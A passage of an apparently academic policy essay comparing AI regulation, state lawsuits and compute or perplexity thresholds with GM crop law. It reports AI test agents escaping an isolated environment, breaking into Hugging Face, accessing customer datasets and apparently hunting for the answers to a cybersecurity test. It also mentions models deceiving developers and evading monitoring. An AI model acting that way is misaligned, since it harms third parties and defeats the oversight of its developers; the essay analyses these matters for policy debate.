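California legislators opened SB 1047 and SB 53 with almost the same words about the state's lead in AI and the benefits they expected in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. In SB 1047 they then warned that AI without proper human control could help create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In SB 53 they listed the risks as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and added several findings in favour of transparency. Both bills combine the catastrophe framing with a good deal of the productive-force framing.

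The framing barely changed between the two bills, but the duties became much lighter, so in this case the framing did not determine how strict the law would be. It did match the criterion that triggers the law. Legislators in California and New York, who worried about catastrophe, chose compute, while those in Colorado, who worried about discrimination, chose the use of a system on people. This is better evidence for the selection claim than a comparison between the United States and Europe, because these states share a federal constitution and much of their political culture.

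States copying existing rules could explain the same pattern. California took its threshold number of computing operations from a federal order, and Colorado's categories of developers, deployers and high-risk systems closely match European ones. But a state has to choose which rules to copy, and its legislators' main worry could plausibly explain that choice.

### Suits over harm to users

States also sued AI companies, starting with Florida in June 2026. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

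Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) summarises the claims that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to harm themselves or others, while pretending to be compassionate. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT, would keep improving it, and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

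State attorneys general can sue a company for misleading customers about a product under ordinary consumer protection law, and they usually ask for fines and an order to change the company's practices. They do not need a law on AI or a position on whether AI might one day escape human control.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A group of attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, then demanded more information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

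California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the state's investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

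California relies on two laws that are much older than modern AI. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and has traditionally applied to problems such as pollution and blocked roads. Courts can extend it to products, and several California cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

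Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation, but the orders probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

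OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would continue to work with the attorney general. Other companies have reported similar incidents, but that is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's own precautions were adequate.

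SB 53, California's new law on frontier AI, was already in force in July but fits the break-in poorly. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a realised catastrophe, and the break-in caused none. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. California's attorney general based his suit on consumer protection and nuisance law rather than SB 53.

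### A suit to stop development

Four days before California sued, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same San Francisco court, seeking a more drastic remedy than California did. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. A day after the filing, no company had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

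Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on that law, and takes much of its evidence from the companies. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The plaintiffs write that, "unfortunately", the defendants "are not wrong" about these risks.

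California similarly uses OpenAI's past warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to show that the company knew the danger. Such warnings help plaintiffs because they make it hard for a company to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. Using them in court also gives companies a reason to say less in future. SB 53 should limit how much large developers can withhold, because it requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments and bars them from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

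The nonprofits face obstacles that California does not. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. A judge may also doubt that a law on business practices lets a court halt an industry's research when Congress and the state legislature have both chosen not to.

### Whether courts come afterwards

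Jasanoff observed that in American biotechnology, innovation goes ahead and the courts sort out grievances "after the fact". The suits over ChatGPT fit this description closely, since OpenAI released the product without anyone's approval and states sued after people reported harm. California also sued over the break-in after harm had occurred, but the order it seeks would govern future testing.

The state laws fit this pattern less well. California enacted SB 53 about ten months before the Hugging Face break-in, and New York and Colorado also legislated about dangers in advance. But the governors of California and New York refused to sign bans on unreasonably risky releases, and the laws they did sign mostly require developers to disclose their practices. Developers can still release a model before disputes about its risks are settled.

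The nonprofits' suit departs from the pattern in its timing, because it seeks to prevent a catastrophe that no court could remedy afterward. There is an American precedent for stopping a technology in court before it does harm: in 1984, a judge halted a field test of engineered bacteria. But that judge was enforcing a specific duty to assess environmental effects, and the nonprofits cannot point to a similar duty. They are asking a judge to decide that developing advanced AI is itself an unlawful business practice.

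Anyone can file such a suit, so the filing alone is weak evidence against Jasanoff. A court order that froze development would be strong evidence against at least the "after the fact" part of her description. If the judge dismissed the case and the companies continued development, her description would fit the outcome well.

### One country, several framings

Jasanoff lists "decentralized norms" among the features of the American approach, and gives surrogacy as an example of how states can disagree. In the 1980s New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce a contract in which a woman had agreed to bear a child for another couple. California's supreme court later ruled that the couple who intended to have the child took priority over the woman who carried it. The two states reached different rules, but both did so in court, after someone had tried the new arrangement.

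American AI policy is at least as divided. Montana passed a "right to compute" law in 2025 that lets the state restrict lawful private use of computing only for a compelling reason and as narrowly as possible. This law is close to the productive-force framing, while California's legislators wrote about biological attacks and loss of control, and Colorado's concern was discrimination. It is hard to fit even the first two into a single American framing of AI.

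The states share a process in which many authorities make rules separately and much of the regulation happens through the courts. Jasanoff's description of American political culture therefore still holds, but the claim that a country's framing of a technology determines how it is regulated is weaker. If the culture permits almost any framing, it cannot explain why a particular state chose one trigger for regulation over another.

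States mattered less in the regulation of GM crops, where federal agencies had taken charge by 1987, but Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on GM food. When the law took effect in 2016, Congress overrode it with the national disclosure standard. Congress could also override state AI laws. The Obernolte and Trahan bill copies the revenue limit and the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, and if passed, it would replace that law with a similar federal one. Colorado's rules on how people use AI could remain in force.

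## Whether the product and process distinction carries over to AI

AI laws now use several triggers: the compute used to train a model, its purpose, what it can do in tests, and the size of the company that built it. Most of these have a rough counterpart in crop law.

A compute threshold resembles a process trigger because it depends on how a developer made the model. Nobody can determine a model's training compute from its answers alone, just as no laboratory can tell an edited plant from a natural mutant with the same DNA. Intended use and measured ability concern the finished model, so they resemble product triggers.

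| AI trigger | Example | Closest crop rule | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | California's SB 53 | The EU's definition by technique | Compute comes in amounts and roughly tracks ability |
| Intended use | The EU's list of high-risk uses | The American split between food and pesticides | Users can put a model to a new use after the sale |
| Measured ability | The NSA's test of cyber skills | Canada's "plants with novel traits" | Testers cannot try every use of a general model |
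| The developing company | The revenue limit in SB 53 | None | The trigger concerns neither the model nor its training |

Compute is an imperfect analogue of genetic engineering. Whether a breeder used recombinant DNA is a poor guide to how dangerous the plant is, but a model trained with more compute is usually more capable than others of its generation. Legislators adopted compute thresholds to find capable models early, so the thresholds use a fact about the process to identify a property of the product. They would no longer serve that purpose if compute stopped tracking capability.

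### Rules on the company

Some proposals concern the developer more than any particular model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants in legislation, including risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of a company's AI research is performed by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Two companies could release equally capable models and still differ on all three measures.

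Like the German "programme" framing, these proposals focus on the institutions behind individual products. But the Germans were wary of the state's own part in the technology. In the company-level proposals, the danger comes from poorly supervised AI, and the state is mostly an overseer. Someone who took the German view would also ask why eight AI companies had put their models on the American military's classified networks, and whether the public had agreed to it. DAIR, which demands that affected communities be able to refuse a system, is closer to the German concern than Amodei is.

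### Two models with the same ability

Suppose two companies, each with $2 billion in annual revenue, build general-purpose models that score the same on every test. One trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The other has better algorithms, so it needs only 200 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, or 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

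| Rule | Larger training run | Smaller training run |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty (revoked) | Covered | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Not covered |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Covered | Covered |
| Trump's order on early access | Covered if the NSA rates its cyber ability high enough, but voluntary | The same |
| EU high-risk rules, once they apply | Covered if it ranks job applicants | The same |

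California would treat the two models differently even though a hacker could do the same damage with either. Similarly, European law treats barley with a deletion made by CRISPR differently from barley with the same deletion made by radiation. The EU's AI Act covers both models only because its threshold is lower. If a third company trained an equally capable model with 8 × 10^24 operations, the presumption would not apply, and the Commission itself would have to designate the model.

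This gap already exists. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more.

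Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible. He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. A lower threshold might not have helped, since the break-in fits SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident poorly, whichever models the law covers.

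### The warning from European crop law

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) use EU law on GM crops to warn against tying rules to a particular technology. They write that because the EU regulated recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which can produce the same commercial traits. The resulting plants may be at least as risky as GM crops. Wang and colleagues borrow Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for products that comply with the text of a rule but defeat its purpose.

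Wang and colleagues' general point is sound, but they do not show that the law pushed breeders towards mutagenesis. The Council deliberately exempted mutagenesis in 1990, so companies that went on using it were doing what the legislators had allowed. Evidence of a push would have to include how many mutant varieties breeders released before and after 1990, which the paper does not report. The Scotts bluegrass, which fell outside USDA's plant-pest rule, is a better example.

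AI developers could respond to a compute threshold in a similar way. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, expect companies to experiment around 10^25 operations and to split a model into several products that each stay near the threshold. They also complain that the EU cannot update the number, but the Act lets the Commission adjust it. A developer who avoids the threshold simply by training with less compute gets a weaker model. But companies improve their algorithms anyway, to save money and beat their rivals, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold even if nobody tries to evade it.

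Wang and colleagues also argue that compute thresholds cover the wrong systems. A bot that spreads misinformation may need little compute, while a harmless climate model may need a great deal. The climate example is a weak objection to the AI Act, whose threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The misinformation example is harder to answer, and it supports their main recommendation to regulate what people do with AI and the consequences.

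They would still accept a technical trigger if rules about use were impractical, if the harm was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweighed the costs. They cite nuclear safety as a field where specific technical rules make sense, and think the risk of catastrophe from general-purpose AI may justify such rules too.

### What compute and ability tests can each do

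A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Officials then have time to check that the company can protect the model from theft and contain it during testing. A rule based on test results from a finished model would apply too late for some of these checks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing when they did so. Compute is also a single number that is fairly easy to verify, and a rule based on it exempts most small companies.

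A threshold can serve as just a filter, as it does in the AI Act, without settling whether a model is dangerous. A false alarm then means some paperwork for the developer, while a dangerous model that the threshold misses may get no scrutiny. This is a good argument for combining a low threshold with tests of ability.

A model's ability is more relevant but harder to establish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test in which novices work through a simulated sequence of steps towards a biological attack, with and without a model's help, and testers compare how often they succeed. Some developers also publish frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. But test results depend on how testers prompt and adapt the model. Wang and colleagues point out that testers can check a tool built for one task against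 known answers, whereas a general-purpose model has no single task, and a customer's later training can change how it behaves.

Fixed score thresholds also go out of date. On MMLU, a standard exam for language models, the best score was 43.9 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so models cannot get much above 93 per cent without cheating. A law with a trigger of 80 per cent, set in 2020, would have covered no model at first and nearly every leading model a few years later. A trigger based on a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, should last longer, but someone still has to keep designing tests for it.

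### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that becomes available partway through training. Developers train large language models in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing code and behaving as an assistant should. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining. If it gave the *N* correct tokens of a test text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

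exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A probability of 1/2 would give a perplexity of 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code, and that GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on it.

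Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

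OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted companies to prove that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that shared limits would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

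A limit of this kind would be much stricter than the compute thresholds now in force. A company that reached it would have to stop until it could show that its safeguards were good enough, whereas a company that exceeds California's threshold has to publish documents. The proposal therefore puts the burden of proof on the company, as the strongest versions of precaution do, but it leaves open who would decide whether the company had met it.

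Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Lorica's main objection, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A third model, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

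Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing the training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. He worries too that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Wang and colleagues worry about mutagenesis for the same reason Kaplan worries about reinforcement learning, which is that a rule about one method could move work to another that is no safer. Kaplan has firmer evidence for this, because AI companies already use both methods and can easily shift resources between them.

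Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on loss could slow progress. He studied 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's capability score from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best models of this type improved by 13.3 points a year. The first figure is 52 per cent of the second, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. A limit on loss would therefore at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and would slow it less if companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for the leading companies' unpublished models.

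Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores are hard to compare across companies because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. He still considers the measure highly useful for following one company's progress. Loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models improved a great deal, and it has fallen sharply since.

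Measuring perplexity tests an unfinished product, a little like judging a maize variety before breeders have made the final crosses. It can give early warning but cannot replace testing the finished product. Pachocki had also wanted other measurements, so he and Kaplan disagree less than the three objections suggest. Kaplan would add measurements of the model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

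### Many uses and fast change

GM maize has a few main uses, and the FDA can compare it with ordinary maize. A single AI model can write children's stories, draft contracts, check code and screen tenants. Wang and colleagues argue that these uses have so little in common that rules for the model as a whole tend to be broad and shallow. The EU therefore has separate rules for models and for uses. This should weaken lock-in, because legislators can replace the trigger for one set of rules without reopening the other.

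AI also changes much faster than crops. European farmers still grow a maize that the EU approved in 1998, but few people would choose a two-year-old AI model. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a widely used capability index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two. Such rapid change can quickly expose a badly chosen regulatory trigger. For example, Anthropic recommended a lower compute threshold less than a year after California enacted one of 10^26 operations.

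But an outdated rule does not disappear by itself. USDA's plant-pest trigger outlasted many of the laboratory tools that had made it workable, because each attempt to replace it failed. Reuel and Undheim say biotechnology regulation has changed constantly for 40 years, and they want officials to revise AI rules just as often. The procedures and details of crop regulation did change often, but the American and European triggers lasted for decades. Letting officials adjust a compute threshold solves only part of this problem, because they may keep lowering the number and never ask whether compute is still the right thing to measure.

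### Developers who ask for limits

Seed companies generally opposed special rules for GM crops, but leading AI developers publicly disagree about which limits to adopt. Their disagreement makes stricter regulation easier to defend and the current light rules less secure.

Regulators could also entrench whichever measure they choose. OpenAI already tracks perplexity, and Anthropic has built ways to measure how much of its research AI performs. If regulators adopted either measure, companies would train staff and plan their research around it, which would give them a reason to resist changing it. These are the set-up and learning costs that Pierson describes. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so they could settle on a shared measure quickly, and smaller developers would have little influence over it.

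The European halt of 1999 offers little encouragement to people who want to pause AI. The five governments could block new GM crops only because every new seed already needed consent. No general law in the United States or the EU requires a company to get approval before it releases a general-purpose model, so AI campaigners have no approvals to block. They need a new law, a court order or an agreement among the companies. Institutions that favour inaction, which helped the opponents of GM crops, would therefore hinder a campaign to pause AI.

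### Borders and military rivalry

Customs officers can turn away a shipload of soya beans, as European officers did in 2009. But developers can move an AI model between countries as a file, and once they publish its weights, people anywhere can copy it. Governments can still order a company to withhold an online service from their citizens.

Grain traders had to separate GM from non-GM shipments, which gave them an interest in stable rules. AI has less of this physical infrastructure, so this source of lock-in is weaker. But a company that offers the same model worldwide may find it cheapest to follow the strictest major law everywhere, and after that it has less reason to support changing the rules.

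Countries competed over exports of GM crops, and governments took their dispute to a trade panel. AI also affects military power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries increasingly regard the most capable systems as vital to their security. A government that accepted a limit on training would want proof that its rivals had accepted it too. Many proposals for an agreement to limit training rely on monitoring large computing centres, and backslashN fears that this will stop working if frontier models need less compute than inspectors expect.

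This rivalry makes restrictive rules less likely to last, because any government that distrusts its rivals has a reason to drop its own rules. It also strengthens countries' commitment to developing AI quickly, since each country's spending gives the others a reason to spend more, but it doesn't strengthen their commitment to any one form of regulation.
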